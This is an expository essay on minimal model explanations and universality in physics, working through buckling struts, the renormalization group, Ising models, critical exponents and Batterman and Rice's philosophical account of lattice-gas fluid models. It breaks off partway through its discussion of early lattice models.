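# Minimal models and universality: explaining collective behaviour without component detail, from fluids to populations of algorithms

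## Explaining a pattern without describing its parts

Water and gasoline consist of very different molecules. A water molecule is small and bent, and electric attraction holds it to its neighbours. Gasoline is a mixture of hundreds of hydrocarbons, chains and rings of carbon that attract one another only weakly. Yet engineers use the same equations to predict how either liquid will move through a pipe. These are the Navier–Stokes equations, and they contain no term for a molecule. They distinguish the two liquids only by a couple of measured numbers, chiefly density and viscosity (resistance to flow). In slow, steady flow through a round pipe, both liquids are at rest against the wall and fastest along the middle, and the speeds in between trace a parabola.

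In *Autonomy of Theories* (2017), the philosopher Robert Batterman asks how systems that differ radically at small scales can behave identically, or nearly so, at everyday scales. The question is easy to miss because the equations work so well. He and Collin Rice had already proposed a general form of answer in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), which is to explain the shared behaviour by showing why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant to it. They call this a minimal model explanation. Its main tool is the renormalization group, a mathematical procedure of repeated averaging that physicists developed for boiling liquids and magnets. The procedure is famous for its technical success, but Goldenfeld (2023), in *There’s Plenty of Room in the Middle*, argues that it also brought about a less noticed revolution in how physicists (and, he thinks, all scientists) should understand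 how science works and what it is for.

### Two questions about a buckling strut

If you press on both ends of a thin, straight strut with a slowly growing force, it gives way sideways at a certain load. NRICH's *Euler's Buckling Formula*, a page for mathematics students, suggests trying this with a matchstick. An ideal strut stays perfectly straight until that load, but a real matchstick, which is never quite straight, bows a little first. NRICH compares the strut at this critical load to a ball at the top of a slope, balanced but ready to roll at the slightest push. If the load stays at this level, the sideways displacement grows until the strut collapses, according to Princeton University's *Buckling Instability*.

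In 2002 Batterman distinguished two things that someone who asks why a matchstick buckled might want to know, according to *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a paper defending his later work with Rice. One is the causal history of that event: whose thumb pressed, how hard, and what slight bow or flaw in the grain sent the wood left rather than right. The other is why struts in general buckle when the load reaches some critical value. The history of one matchstick does little to answer the general question, because matchsticks with different flaws also buckle.

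The answer to the general question goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. The University of Illinois' *Introductory Solid Mechanics* gives a formula for a strut with a hinge at each end, in which the critical load depends on the stiffness of the material, the size and shape of the cross-section, and the length. Doubling the length cuts the critical load to a quarter. Steel and oak are chemically very different, but the formula represents each by one number, its stiffness, much as the flow equations represent water and gasoline by their density and viscosity. The formula does not include the flaw in the grain.

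Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, makes the same distinction with rainbows. Someone might ask why a particular rainbow has its spacing and brightness, and the answer might have to mention the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. They might also ask why rainbows in different showers have the same spacing and brightness even though the drops differ. Batterman suggests ("It is arguable") that explaining every past rainbow individually would still not explain why they share these features.

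A dice game shows how a full account of a pattern's parts can leave something unexplained. A player marks the corners of a triangle 1, 2 and 3 and starts from one of them. She throws a three-sided die, moves halfway towards the corner that comes up, and draws a dot there. She then repeats this from each new dot for a few thousand throws. The dots form a triangle with triangular holes in it, and smaller holes around those, down to the finest scale the pencil allows. Another player, with entirely different throws, gets the same figure. A physicist who could trace the mechanics of every throw in one game could account for each dot, and so for the whole picture on that sheet. She would not yet have explained why other sequences of throws lead to the same picture. This is a further fact, because some sequences, such as an endless run of 3s, do not.

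The example is Batterman's, and the philosopher Daniel Cohnitz discusses it to argue against him. In *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, Cohnitz defends the view that an explanation is better the more it reveals of the complete underlying story, down to the most basic mechanism. He doubts that Batterman's account of the general pattern succeeds, but he grants that the question about the pattern is a good one and ought to have an answer. The two disagree about what a good answer looks like.

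### A working vocabulary

A *component* is one of the interacting parts of a system. In a traffic jam the components are the cars; in other systems they are molecules, organisms, traders or programs. What counts as a component depends on what one wants to find out. A car has pistons, and the pistons have atoms, but a model of a jam can leave out both. As the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999) advise in *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, "Don't model bulldozers with quarks." *Large-scale behaviour* is what the components do together, described without singling out any of them. Examples are the length of the jam and the speed at which it moves backwards along the road, even though every car in it faces forwards.

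*Universality* means that systems with different components show the same large-scale behaviour. Batterman calls it a technical term for something quite ordinary, and gives the rainbow as an everyday example. Careful measurements can also show it. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim collected data for eight fluids near their critical points, the temperature and pressure beyond which a liquid and its vapour are no longer distinct. When he expressed density and temperature as fractions of each fluid's critical values, all eight sets fell on one curve.

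A claim of universality applies only to certain quantities under certain conditions, and anyone who makes one should explain where it stops holding. Water and gasoline obey the same simple flow equations but differ in how they burn. Ketchup, which thins when shaken, does not obey those equations. Rainbows keep their pattern only while the drops are large enough; the tiny droplets in fog produce a broad, almost white bow.

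Two more terms help describe changes in large-scale behaviour. An *order parameter* measures collective order, and a *control parameter* is the quantity varied to change it. For the matchstick, the order parameter is the sideways bend and the control parameter is the load. In the ideal case, the matchstick stays straight below the critical load, with neither side preferred, and bends to one side above it. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau introduced the idea of an order parameter in 1937 for changes in matter such as the loss of magnetism in hot iron. There the order parameter is the net magnetization and the control parameter is temperature. Above a critical temperature, the magnetization is zero and no direction is preferred; as the iron cools below it, the iron becomes magnetized in a particular direction. For boiling water in a closed vessel, the order parameter is the difference in density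 between liquid and vapour, which shrinks to zero as the water approaches its critical temperature.

Batterman and Rice take the idea of a *minimal model* from Nigel Goldenfeld's 1992 textbook on phase transitions. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes the contrast behind the idea, which is between two ways to model a system. One is to include as many fine details as possible, to make the model a faithful likeness. The other is to capture all the microscopic physics in as few numbers as possible and study what is left. For the second approach, Goldenfeld wrote, the right starting point is the model that "most economically caricatures the essential physics".

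Buckling shows the difference. A faithful model of a matchstick would include its fibres, its taper and the small knot near one end, and a computer could calculate from these how that matchstick bends. The Illinois course also treats a much cruder model, in which two rigid rods are joined end to end by a spring that resists folding. No real matchstick has all its flexibility at a single point. Still, the rods stay in line up to a critical load and fold beyond it, and a student can see why in a few lines of working. The load tends to push the joint further out, the spring tends to pull it back, and at the critical load the two tendencies are equal.

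The folding rods give only a rough picture of the matchstick, since their critical load depends on a spring that the matchstick does not have. Physicists claim more for their best minimal models. In *Something from (almost) nothing*, a talk about his work on turbulence, pattern formation and biology, Goldenfeld says that minimal models can predict specific experimental values with no adjustable parameters, and he credits universality for this. He adds that the quantities must be "appropriately-chosen", so a model is accurate only for some measurements. Batterman and Rice's leading example is even cruder than the rods, a toy fluid of particles that hop about on a hexagonal grid, but it reproduces the parabolic profile of flow speeds across a pipe.

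### What one learns, and about what

Without examining a column's microscopic structure, someone who knows its critical load and current load can tell which regime it is in, meaning what kind of behaviour to expect under present conditions. They can also tell how much margin remains and what would reduce or restore it. Adding weight brings the column closer to buckling. Shortening it or using a stiffer material increases the margin. A brace at mid-height does too, because each half then behaves like a column of half the length.

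An engineer who calculates the load at which a column will fail does not learn which way it will fall or which fibre will tear first. The flow equations give the pressure needed to push a given number of litres a minute through a pipe, but not where a particular molecule will be a second from now. A traffic engineer may know that a jam is bound to form on a road this full without knowing which driver will brake first. Often this missing detail doesn't matter, but the driver who caused the jam, or the police officer who has to write the report, needs to know who braked first.

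Explaining a pattern without describing its parts still seems to require some knowledge of them. Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who wrote that a physicist proposing an order parameter in effect admits that "I may not understand the microscopic phenomena at all", but believes that those phenomena have certain general properties. Fisher had in mind properties such as locality, meaning that components act on those near them, and symmetry, as when no direction in a magnet is special beforehand. His historical example was superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction at temperatures close to absolute zero. Physicists described it in this way, assuming a few broad facts about its atoms, before they understood in detail what the atoms were doing.

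### Programs in place of molecules

The same bet is appealing when the components are computer programs. Suppose that several hundred trading programs from rival firms buy and sell in one market, or that a crowd of agents built on different language models exchange messages and have to settle on a common choice. Nobody could explain the collective behaviour program by program, because the firms keep their code secret and a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, fixed in training, that no one can read as a list of instructions.

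But perhaps it is unnecessary. Whether such a population settles on one option, splits, or swings back and forth might depend on a few broad facts, such as how strongly each program follows the others and how many others it can observe. The most popular option's lead over its rivals would be a natural order parameter, and the strength of following would be a natural control parameter. One could then ask whether populations of quite different programs change regime in the same way, as the eight fluids do. As with the strut, asking why prices fell on a certain Tuesday afternoon is different from asking why markets full of such programs are prone to sudden falls.

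*Economics made simple with physics models* (2017), a short news article, gives the example of a market that suddenly panics, which a physicist might describe with a model first devised to explain magnetism. The article allows that physical and economic systems may both have universal features, but it identifies foresight as the main difference, since what people do in an economy now may depend on what they think will happen. This is a reason to hesitate before carrying the method over to economics. A molecule in a pipe responds to the molecules pushing on it at that moment, whereas a trader who expects prices to fall sells today, and if enough others expect the same, their sales produce the fall.

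A *strategic component* is one whose behaviour depends on what it expects the other components, or the whole system, to do. Programs can be strategic components as well as people. For example, a trading program might forecast other programs' orders and act on the forecast.

Components that act strategically, such as traders, could upset this reasoning in at least two ways. First, news of one trader's odd habit can reach all the others at once, and all of them can act on it, whereas a flaw in one fibre of a matchstick acts first on the fibres beside it. This puts in doubt the locality that Fisher counted on. Second, publishing a theory can change how traders behave, whereas publishing Euler's formula doesn't change the load at which a column buckles. If traders read that panics begin once prices have dropped by a tenth, some will sell after a drop of a twentieth, making the published figure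 wrong.

On the other hand, traders' expectations may be another detail that averages out. If their guesses err in different directions, the errors may largely cancel, and the market as a whole may behave much as it would if nobody had guessed.

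## How repeated averaging removes microscopic detail

The central limit theorem is the standard mathematical result about errors that cancel. The sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how each one behaves. Textbooks usually prove this for the whole sum at once, but Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, builds the sum by repeated doubling, which makes the theorem one of the simplest examples of renormalization.

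### Adding in pairs

We add an independent copy of a random quantity to the original, divide the total by √2, and repeat the process with the result as the new quantity. The adding is coarse-graining, since one number replaces two, and the dividing is rescaling, which keeps the spread from growing. After ten rounds, a single number summarises 1,024 of the originals.

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, and the second is the variance, or spread. The third measures lopsidedness (skewness), and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a bell curve. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (2025) derives how one round changes each cumulant. Cumulants of independent quantities add, so adding an independent copy doubles each one. Dividing the sum by √2 then divides the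 n-th cumulant by 2^(n/2), so one round multiplies it by 2^(1−n/2).

| Cumulant | Factor per round | Factor after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 1.41 | 32 |
| 2 (variance) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (skewness) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 4 (tails) | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Suppose one bet wins £3 a quarter of the time and otherwise loses £1, while another wins or loses £1.73 with equal probability. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 3, but anyone who watched a few plays could tell them apart. Now add the results of each bet in pairs, divide by √2 to keep the variance fixed, and repeat. After ten rounds, the third cumulant of the first bet has fallen from 6 to about 0.19, and the rescaled totals from the two bets have almost the same distribution. Someone who saw only those totals would need a great many of them to tell which bet produced them.

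The mean, by contrast, grows with each round. An average gain of one penny per bet is small compared with swings of a pound or two, but after ten rounds it has become 32 pence and the swings are no larger. Casinos make their profit from this effect. To reach a bell curve that no longer changes, we have to subtract the mean at the start. The bell curve with mean zero is a fixed point of the procedure because its third and higher cumulants are already zero and its variance doesn't change.

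The argument assumes that the variance is finite, but some distributions have no finite variance. One example is the distribution of points where flashes hit a very long wall, when the lamp stands one metre away, turning steadily and flashing at random moments. Most of these flashes land near the point closest to the lamp, but occasionally one leaves almost parallel to the wall and lands kilometres away. The average of two landing points has the same distribution as a single landing point, so averaging a thousand flashes locates the lamp no better than one flash does. Adding two landing points and dividing by √2 therefore widens the distribution at every round, whereas dividing by 2 leaves it unchanged. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that changing the divisor produces a whole family of fixed points, the Lévy stable laws,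 each with its own set of starting distributions that flow to it. Which fixed point a distribution reaches depends on how fast the chance of extreme values falls off, and averaging still removes most other details.

### A row of spins

This form of the theorem also requires the quantities to be independent. In a magnet near its critical temperature, atoms influence their neighbours so strongly that even distant atoms tend to line up. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that a well-defined limit in this case requires a different way of regrouping the variables and a different limit theorem.

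Physicists usually study this in the *Ising model*, which Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising proposed in the early 1920s. Each point of a grid has a spin, a tiny magnet that can only point up (+1) or down (−1). The *coupling* K measures how strongly neighbouring spins tend to align, and the *field* h measures how strongly each spin is biased towards up or down. Each arrangement of the spins has a probability proportional to exp(KA + hB). Multiplying the two spins in each neighbouring pair and adding up the results gives A, so a matching pair adds 1 and an opposed pair subtracts 1. B is the sum of all the spins. Heating the magnet lowers K, because K is the interaction strength divided by the temperature.

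In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping the spins into blocks and treating each block as a single spin. *Universality in Non-Equilibrium Quantum Systems* (2020) describes this as zooming out by hand. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* defines the common ways to choose the *block spin*. It can be the average of the spins in the block, or the sign of the majority. In *decimation*, one keeps some of the original spins and discards the rest after summing over all their possible directions. One then shrinks the picture until the block spins are as close together as the original spins were, and asks what values of K and h would make ordinary spins behave like the block spins. The procedure therefore turns one model into another.

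For a single row of spins with no field, the calculation takes a few lines. Remove every second spin. Each removed spin had a surviving neighbour on either side. If the two survivors match, the spin between them contributes a weight of e^(2K) when it matches them too and e^(−2K) when it doesn't. If they differ, it contributes 1 whichever way it points. Adding up, the survivors are cosh 2K times as likely to match as to differ, where cosh 2K is the average of e^(2K) and e^(−2K). Two spins joined directly by a coupling K′ are e^(2K′) times as likely to match as to differ. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives the rule in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024):

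tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) rises from 0 at K = 0 towards 1 as K becomes large. In this row, tanh K is also the average product of two neighbouring spins, so the rule means that the correlation between two spins linked through a third is the product of the correlations over the two links. Since each of these is less than 1, correlation weakens with each additional link.

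Starting from K = 1, the rule gives about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Each further round brings K closer to zero, where every spin points up or down independently of the others. At K = 1, neighbouring spins match 88% of the time, spins two places apart 79%, four apart 67%, and eight apart 56%, which is not much better than chance. Keeping one spin in three instead of one in two replaces the square in the rule with a cube, but K still approaches zero.

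Since tanh K is below 1 for any finite K, the same thing happens at any coupling strength. Every row above absolute zero looks disordered from far enough away, so it never becomes a magnet. That distance can be large, though. The *correlation length* is roughly the distance over which spins still tend to match, and *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes that each decimation halves it, measured in the new spacing. The correlation length is under four spacings at K = 1 but about 200 at K = 3, so a row of twenty spins at K = 3 would usually look fully ordered.

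### Two dimensions

The row is easy to coarse-grain because each removed spin has only two neighbours, so removing it can only produce a coupling between them. Removing a spin from a square grid couples its four neighbours to one another, including pairs that had no direct coupling before, and adds a term that depends on all four at once. The next round produces more terms. Kadanoff had assumed that the block spins would behave like another Ising model. Kenneth Wilson, who turned the idea into a method of calculation in 1971, instead treated the Ising model as one point in a much larger space, with an axis for every coupling that could appear. Repeated coarse-graining moves a system from point to point through this space.

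With no field, an Ising model on a square grid can end up in one of three places. If K is below about 0.44 it flows to complete disorder, as the row does. If K is above that value it flows to complete order, because the majority becomes more secure as the blocks get larger. At the critical value itself it flows to a fixed point that is neither ordered nor disordered. Batterman explains what such a system looks like, following Kadanoff: there are patches of up spins inside patches of down spins inside larger patches of up spins, at every size. Zooming out leaves the picture statistically the same. The correlation length is infinite and half of infinity is still infinity. (Strictly, this needs an infinite magnet, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.)

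Similarly, a pencil balanced on its point stays up only until something disturbs it. The quantum mechanics textbook *From Qubit to Qubit* (Levy, 2026) treats the error threshold of a quantum computer as an unstable fixed point of this kind. Each added layer of error correction makes errors rarer below the threshold and more common above it.

Close to a fixed point, coarse-graining is approximately linear. There is a set of directions in the space of couplings along which each step multiplies a small displacement by a constant. If the blocks are b spins wide, the constant is b^y, with a different y for each direction. It has to be a power of b because coarse-graining twice by a factor of 2 must have the same effect as coarse-graining once by a factor of 4.

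The displacement grows along directions with positive y, which are called *relevant*, and shrinks along those with negative y, which are called *irrelevant*. Directions with y = 0 are *marginal*. The table of cumulants contains all three cases. Its block size is 2 and y = 1 − n/2, so the mean is relevant (y = 1/2), the variance is marginal (y = 0) and the skewness is irrelevant (y = −1/2).

The Ising fixed point has two relevant directions, the distance t from the critical temperature and the field h. On the square grid their exact exponents are y_t = 1 and y_h = 15/8, so doubling the scale doubles t and multiplies a small field by 2^(15/8), or about 3.7. Of the irrelevant directions, the slowest to shrink usually matters most. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, give its exponent for this model as 2 (so y = −2), which means each doubling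 cuts the displacement to a quarter.

A block two spins wide contains four spins. If the four were independent, their biases would add up to four times the original while their random spread doubled, so the bias would only double relative to the noise. If they always pointed the same way, the block would respond like one spin in a field four times as strong. With a figure of 3.7, critical spins are much nearer to the second case. A bias of one part in a thousand grows to roughly 1 once the blocks are about 40 spins wide, whereas independent spins would need blocks about 1,000 wide, each containing about a million spins.

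Universality depends on irrelevant details, meaning those whose effects shrink under repeated averaging. Suppose that two magnets differ in how strongly each spin is coupled to its diagonal neighbours. A stronger coupling helps the magnet to order, which raises its critical temperature. Once each magnet is at its own critical temperature, the remaining difference shrinks with each round of averaging, and both flow to the same fixed point. All the systems that flow there form a *universality class*. In the language of dynamics, the class is the fixed point's basin of attraction, but a system enters it only if the relevant quantities are set to their critical values.

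This is also why some critical points are harder to reach than others. In iron with no magnet nearby, up and down are equivalent, so h is already zero and the experimenter only has to find the right temperature. Water has no exact symmetry of that kind, so the experimenter has to adjust both temperature and pressure.

### From growth factors to measurable numbers

Experimenters measure *critical exponents* rather than measuring y directly. These exponents are the powers with which large-scale quantities grow or vanish as a system approaches its critical point. Near the critical temperature, the correlation length ξ grows as t^(−ν), and the susceptibility χ, which is how much magnetization a small field produces, grows as t^(−γ). Below the critical temperature, the magnetization vanishes as |t|^β.

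The first of these follows from the growth of t. Coarse-graining by b divides the correlation length by b and multiplies t by b^(y_t). After enough coarse-graining, the rescaled t is about 1, so the system is no longer close to critical and its correlation length is about one block spacing. The blocks are then about as wide as the original correlation length, so ξ is proportional to t^(−1/y_t) and ν = 1/y_t.

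For the susceptibility one needs the free energy per spin, f, a quantity whose rate of change with the field gives the magnetization. In d dimensions a block contains b^d spins, so the part of f responsible for critical behaviour obeys

f(t, h) = b^(−d) f(b^(y_t) t, b^(y_h) h)

Differentiating twice with respect to h gives the susceptibility, and each differentiation brings out a factor of b^(y_h):

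χ(t) = b^(2y_h − d) χ(b^(y_t) t)

Again choose the block size so that the rescaled t is about 1. The χ on the right is then an ordinary number, b is the correlation length, and the susceptibility is proportional to ξ^(2y_h − d). But γ/ν is by definition the power that links the two. On the square grid, therefore,

γ/ν = 2y_h − d = 15/4 − 2 = 7/4

When the correlation length doubles, the magnet becomes about 3.4 times as sensitive to a field. Differentiating the free energy with respect to the field once instead of twice gives the magnetization exponent, β = (d − y_h)/y_t, which is 1/8 in two dimensions.

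These formulas contain neither the critical temperature nor the coupling strength. Two magnets can have very different critical temperatures and still share every exponent. The formulas do not supply y_t and y_h, however. In two dimensions, these come from exact solutions of the model, the first of which Lars Onsager published in 1944. Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly, but Pelissetto and Vicari report values from computer simulations, 1.588 for y_t and 2.482 for y_h, which give a β of about 0.326.

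### Fluids and magnets in the laboratory

In 1895 Pierre Curie noticed that his magnetization curves for nickel looked like the density curves of carbon dioxide near its critical point, as *Critical-point universality and fluids* (Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, 1977) recounts. The Ising model helps explain the resemblance. To represent a fluid, the model divides a vessel into small cells. An up spin means that a cell contains a molecule, a down spin means that it is empty, and the coupling between spins represents the attraction between molecules. In 1952 Tsung Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang showed that this simplified fluid is mathematically the same as the Ising magnet. The model treats full and empty cells symmetrically, which a real fluid does not, but J. Hubbard and Peter Schofield showed twenty years later that the asymmetry of real fluids does not affect the leading behaviour near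 the critical point.

Guggenheim's 1945 plot, in which eight fluids fell on one curve, had already given a value for the exponent β. According to a lecture note, *Law of corresponding states*, the difference in density between liquid and vapour, as a fraction of the critical density, is about 7/2 × (1 − T/T_c)^(1/3), where T_c is the critical temperature. So β is about 1/3, whereas the older theory of Johannes van der Waals gives 1/2. The difference is easy to see in data. When a fluid comes a hundred times closer to its critical temperature, the density gap shrinks tenfold under a square-root law but less than fivefold under Guggenheim's law.

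An exponent of one third still differs from the predicted 0.326, and for decades better measurements widened the gap, giving values near 0.35 for fluids. Levelt Sengers and colleagues attribute this to experimenters not getting close enough to the critical point, where repeated averaging removes more of the irrelevant detail. Gravity made it hard to get closer. A fluid near its critical point is so easy to compress that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom, so even a sample a millimetre tall contains a range of densities.

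Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover made use of the sagging. They shone light through a thin cell of fluid and worked out the density at each height from how the light bent, in a seven-layered thermostat that held its temperature to 20 millionths of a degree. Within 0.01% of the critical temperature, β dropped to between 0.321 and 0.328 for xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride. They also contaminated a sample of sulphur hexafluoride on purpose, and the exponents did not change. Sandra Greer found a similar value for isobutyric acid mixed with water, where the two liquids separate as they cool. (Some of her colleagues regretted the choice, because the mixture smelled of rancid tennis shoes.)

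Pelissetto and Vicari collected later results, including some for magnets whose crystal structure makes the spins point along a single axis, as Ising spins do.

| System | What vanishes at the critical point | Measured β | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon, carbon dioxide, sulphur hexafluoride | Density difference | 0.321 to 0.328 | Levelt Sengers and colleagues |
| Isobutyric acid and water | Difference in composition | 0.328 | Levelt Sengers and colleagues |
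| Simple fluids, later experiments | Density difference | 0.324 ± 0.002; 0.327 ± 0.002; 0.341 ± 0.002 | Pelissetto and Vicari |
| Single-axis magnets (two most precise) | Magnetization | 0.325 ± 0.002; 0.331 ± 0.006 | Pelissetto and Vicari |
| Three-dimensional Ising model (theory) | Magnetization | 0.3265 ± 0.0003 | Pelissetto and Vicari |

The fluid measurement of 0.341 is well outside its stated error, but the others agree closely, across substances that have almost nothing else in common. However, *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) argues that fluids may not belong with the Ising model at all, citing data on neon, nitrogen, methane and hydrogen deuteride that fit a single power of 0.355. Those data run from about 0.013% to 2% away from the critical temperature, stopping just short of the range where Hocken and Moldover saw the exponent fall, which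 weakens the objection. It still has some force, because reconciling the wider data with the Ising value requires correction terms, and a formula with more adjustable terms is easier to fit.

Two-dimensional systems provide a separate check, since the theory predicts a very different number for them. Physicists make them from magnetic films a few atoms thick or from a single layer of gas on a surface. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) describes two experiments that agreed with the exact value of 1/8, the later one a 1995 measurement on a ferromagnet. A broad survey, *Universal Window for Two Dimensional Critical Exponents* (2008), found that measured values of β cluster around 0.12, as expected for Ising systems, and around 0.23, as expected for spins that can turn freely in a plane. Many values fell in between, so real films fit these two groups less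 neatly than the theory might suggest. The survey links some of the intermediate values to crystals that weakly favour certain spin directions in the plane.

### What decides the class

Under the renormalization group, only the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter matter for systems with short-range forces. Levelt Sengers and colleagues list several details that don't matter, including the layout of the grid and the number of values each spin can take.

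Dimension has the larger effect. A row of Ising spins has no transition above absolute zero, a sheet has β = 1/8, and a solid block has β = 0.3265. A material's crystal structure does not always reveal which dimension applies. The uranium compounds UCoAl and URhAl have the same layered structure and the same preference for a single magnetic axis, and differ only in that one contains cobalt and the other rhodium. According to *Different universality classes of isostructural UTX compounds* (2020), the cobalt compound behaves like a three-dimensional Ising magnet and the rhodium compound like a two-dimensional one.

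Symmetry here mostly means the number of independent directions the order parameter has. An Ising spin has one, up or down. A spin that can turn in a plane has two, and one that can point anywhere in space has three. In three dimensions β rises only slightly along this series, from 0.325 to 0.346 to 0.365 in the 1977 estimates, so the differences are easy to miss. Superfluid helium's order parameter has two components, which puts it in a different class from carbon dioxide and xenon, although Batterman, relying on figures that Kadanoff compiled in 1971, groups all three together. Other exponents separate the classes more clearly. Levelt Sengers and colleagues quote a measured ν of 0.67 ± 0.01 for helium, against predictions of 0.669 for the two-component class and 0.630 for the Ising class. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (2019) also assigns helium to the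 two-component class and water to the Ising class. It describes an experiment flown on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1992 to measure helium's exponent with less interference from gravity.

The range of the forces also matters. If each component responds weakly to a very large number of others, it effectively responds to their average, so local fluctuations hardly affect it. Van der Waals's theory is then correct, and β is 1/2 in any number of dimensions.

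A system can also appear to be in one class when it belongs to another. David Jasnow and Michael Wortis studied magnets whose spins can point in any direction but slightly prefer one axis. At some distance from the critical point, such a magnet has the exponents of the three-component class because the preference is too weak to have a noticeable effect. But the preference is relevant, so it grows as one zooms out, and close enough to the critical point the magnet behaves like an Ising system. An experimenter who stopped too far from the critical point would put the magnet in the wrong class, even with good data.

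All these exponents describe systems in equilibrium. The classes for how fast a system recovers from a disturbance are narrower, because they also depend on conservation laws. In a sealed vessel, an overly dense patch can thin out only if molecules move elsewhere, whereas an Ising spin can flip where it is.

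## Batterman and Rice's account of minimal models

Conservation laws are also central to the example that Batterman and Rice use most, the toy fluid of particles that hop on a hexagonal grid. They ask why such a crude model, which looks like no real fluid, can help to explain how real fluids flow. They reject what they take to be the usual answer, that the model accurately represents a few features of real fluids.

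### Accuracy and explanation

Batterman and Rice think that a minimal model such as the toy fluid must be accurate about a few things to explain anything, but that this accuracy isn't what makes it explanatory. In the same way, a key must be rigid to open a lock, but its rigidity doesn't explain why it opens that lock and not another.

Batterman and Rice use the name "common features" for any account on which a model explains by representing its target accurately. In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, a critique of their paper, Povich (2018) splits such accounts into two claims, that an explanation accurately represents all and only the relevant features and that it explains because it represents them. Povich takes Batterman and Rice, roughly, to accept a good part of the first claim and deny the second.

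The accounts that Batterman and Rice criticise differ widely in what they require of an explanatory model. For mechanists such as Carl Craver and David Kaplan, a model explains when its parts correspond to the parts of a real mechanism and the links between them correspond to causes. Michael Strevens, who defends a difference-making account, starts from the full causal story and removes whatever could have been different without changing the outcome. He can therefore accept a model that leaves out molecules, since on his view it leaves out only what made no difference. Christopher Pincock does not restrict explanation to causes and asks whether the mathematics mirrors some structure in the world. In all three accounts, though, the accurate part of the model is also the part that explains.

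### A fluid made of arrows

Kadanoff, in *On two levels* (1986), describes the toy fluid, which physicists call a lattice gas. Each particle sits at a point of the grid and carries an arrow representing its momentum. The arrows all have the same length, and each points in one of six directions. At each step, every particle moves to the neighbouring point in the direction of its arrow. If the arrows that meet at a point add up to zero, they all turn anticlockwise through 60°. Otherwise the particles pass through one another.

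Suppose two particles meet head-on, one travelling east and the other west. Their momenta cancel, so both turn and leave in opposite directions along a line at 60° to their original one. There are still two particles, and their total momentum is still zero.

Averaging the velocities of many particles in a region gives the flow there. A single particle has only one speed and six possible directions, but the average over a thousand particles can point in any direction. Kadanoff compares a simulation of this gas behind a moving cylinder with a photograph of smoke behind a cylinder in a wind tunnel, and the swirls look alike. That comparison is only qualitative, but Kadanoff, McNamara and Zanetti ran a stricter test in *A Poiseuille Viscometer for Lattice Gas Automata* (1987), pushing the gas along a channel with a uniform force. The momentum across the channel closely followed the predicted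 parabola. The viscosity they calculated from this flow agreed with the value another group had obtained from the rate at which sideways waves die away.

According to Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, the equations of fluid flow come from three basic ideas: locality, symmetry (here, that the fluid behaves the same way in every direction) and conservation (that particles and momentum move around but never disappear).

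With these ideas, the parabola takes only a few lines to derive. Let the channel run from y = −a to y = a, and let a constant force g push on each unit of fluid. In a steady flow, momentum cannot pile up anywhere. The layer of fluid between −y and y gains momentum at a rate of 2gy per unit length, so it has to lose gy through each of its two faces. By locality, the amount that crosses a face depends on how quickly the speed v changes there. For gentle flows, it is proportional to that change, and the constant of proportionality is the viscosity μ. So

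μ dv/dy = −gy

and, since the fluid is at rest against the walls,

v = g(a² − y²)/2μ

The collisions affect this formula only through μ. Doubling μ halves the speed everywhere and leaves the profile a parabola.

### The argument

Goldenfeld and Kadanoff conclude that the toy fluid behaves like a real one "simply because its steps obey the three fundamental laws of fluid motion". This sounds like a common features account, and Batterman and Rice think it is incomplete. The derivation above, for example, assumes that one number, μ, can stand in for everything that happens when molecules collide, but it doesn't show why this holds for water, gasoline and arrows on a grid.

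Their argument starts from the claim that the lattice gas helps to explain a pattern found in very different fluids. It shares locality, conservation and symmetry with them and otherwise misrepresents them almost completely. They then claim that listing the shared features leaves three things unexplained:

- why these features are necessary for the pattern
- why all the other details are irrelevant to it
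- why such different fluids have these features in common

On Batterman and Rice's view, a physicist explains them by finding the boundaries of the universality class, which means showing which systems behave alike at large scales and which do not. The lattice gas can stand in for water because both belong to the class, and a different model from the class would have done just as well. They conclude that common features accounts are wrong about models of this kind.

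The demonstration deals most directly with the irrelevant details. Repeated coarse-graining removes them, as it removed the differences between the two bets. Once physicists know which systems belong to the class, they can look at what the members share. Batterman and Rice describe the discovery of locality, conservation and symmetry as a by-product of this work, and they think it also explains why these are the common features. The necessity of the features is then supposed to follow. If everything else can vary without disturbing the pattern, then the pattern must depend on what stays the same. (Povich objects that the procedure shows *that* the details are irrelevant without showing why.)

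That inference needs more support, because a feature that every member shares might still be irrelevant to the pattern. For example, every fluid anyone has poured through a pipe was on or near the Earth. Showing that a feature is necessary requires systems that lack both the feature and the pattern. Early attempts to build a lattice gas produced some such systems.

Boghosian, in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* (1999), describes Kadanoff and Jack Swift's 1968 lattice model of a fluid. Its particles moved in four directions on a square grid, and it conserved particles, momentum and energy. Sound travelled through it but, unlike in a real fluid, faded at a rate that depended on its direction relative to the grid.

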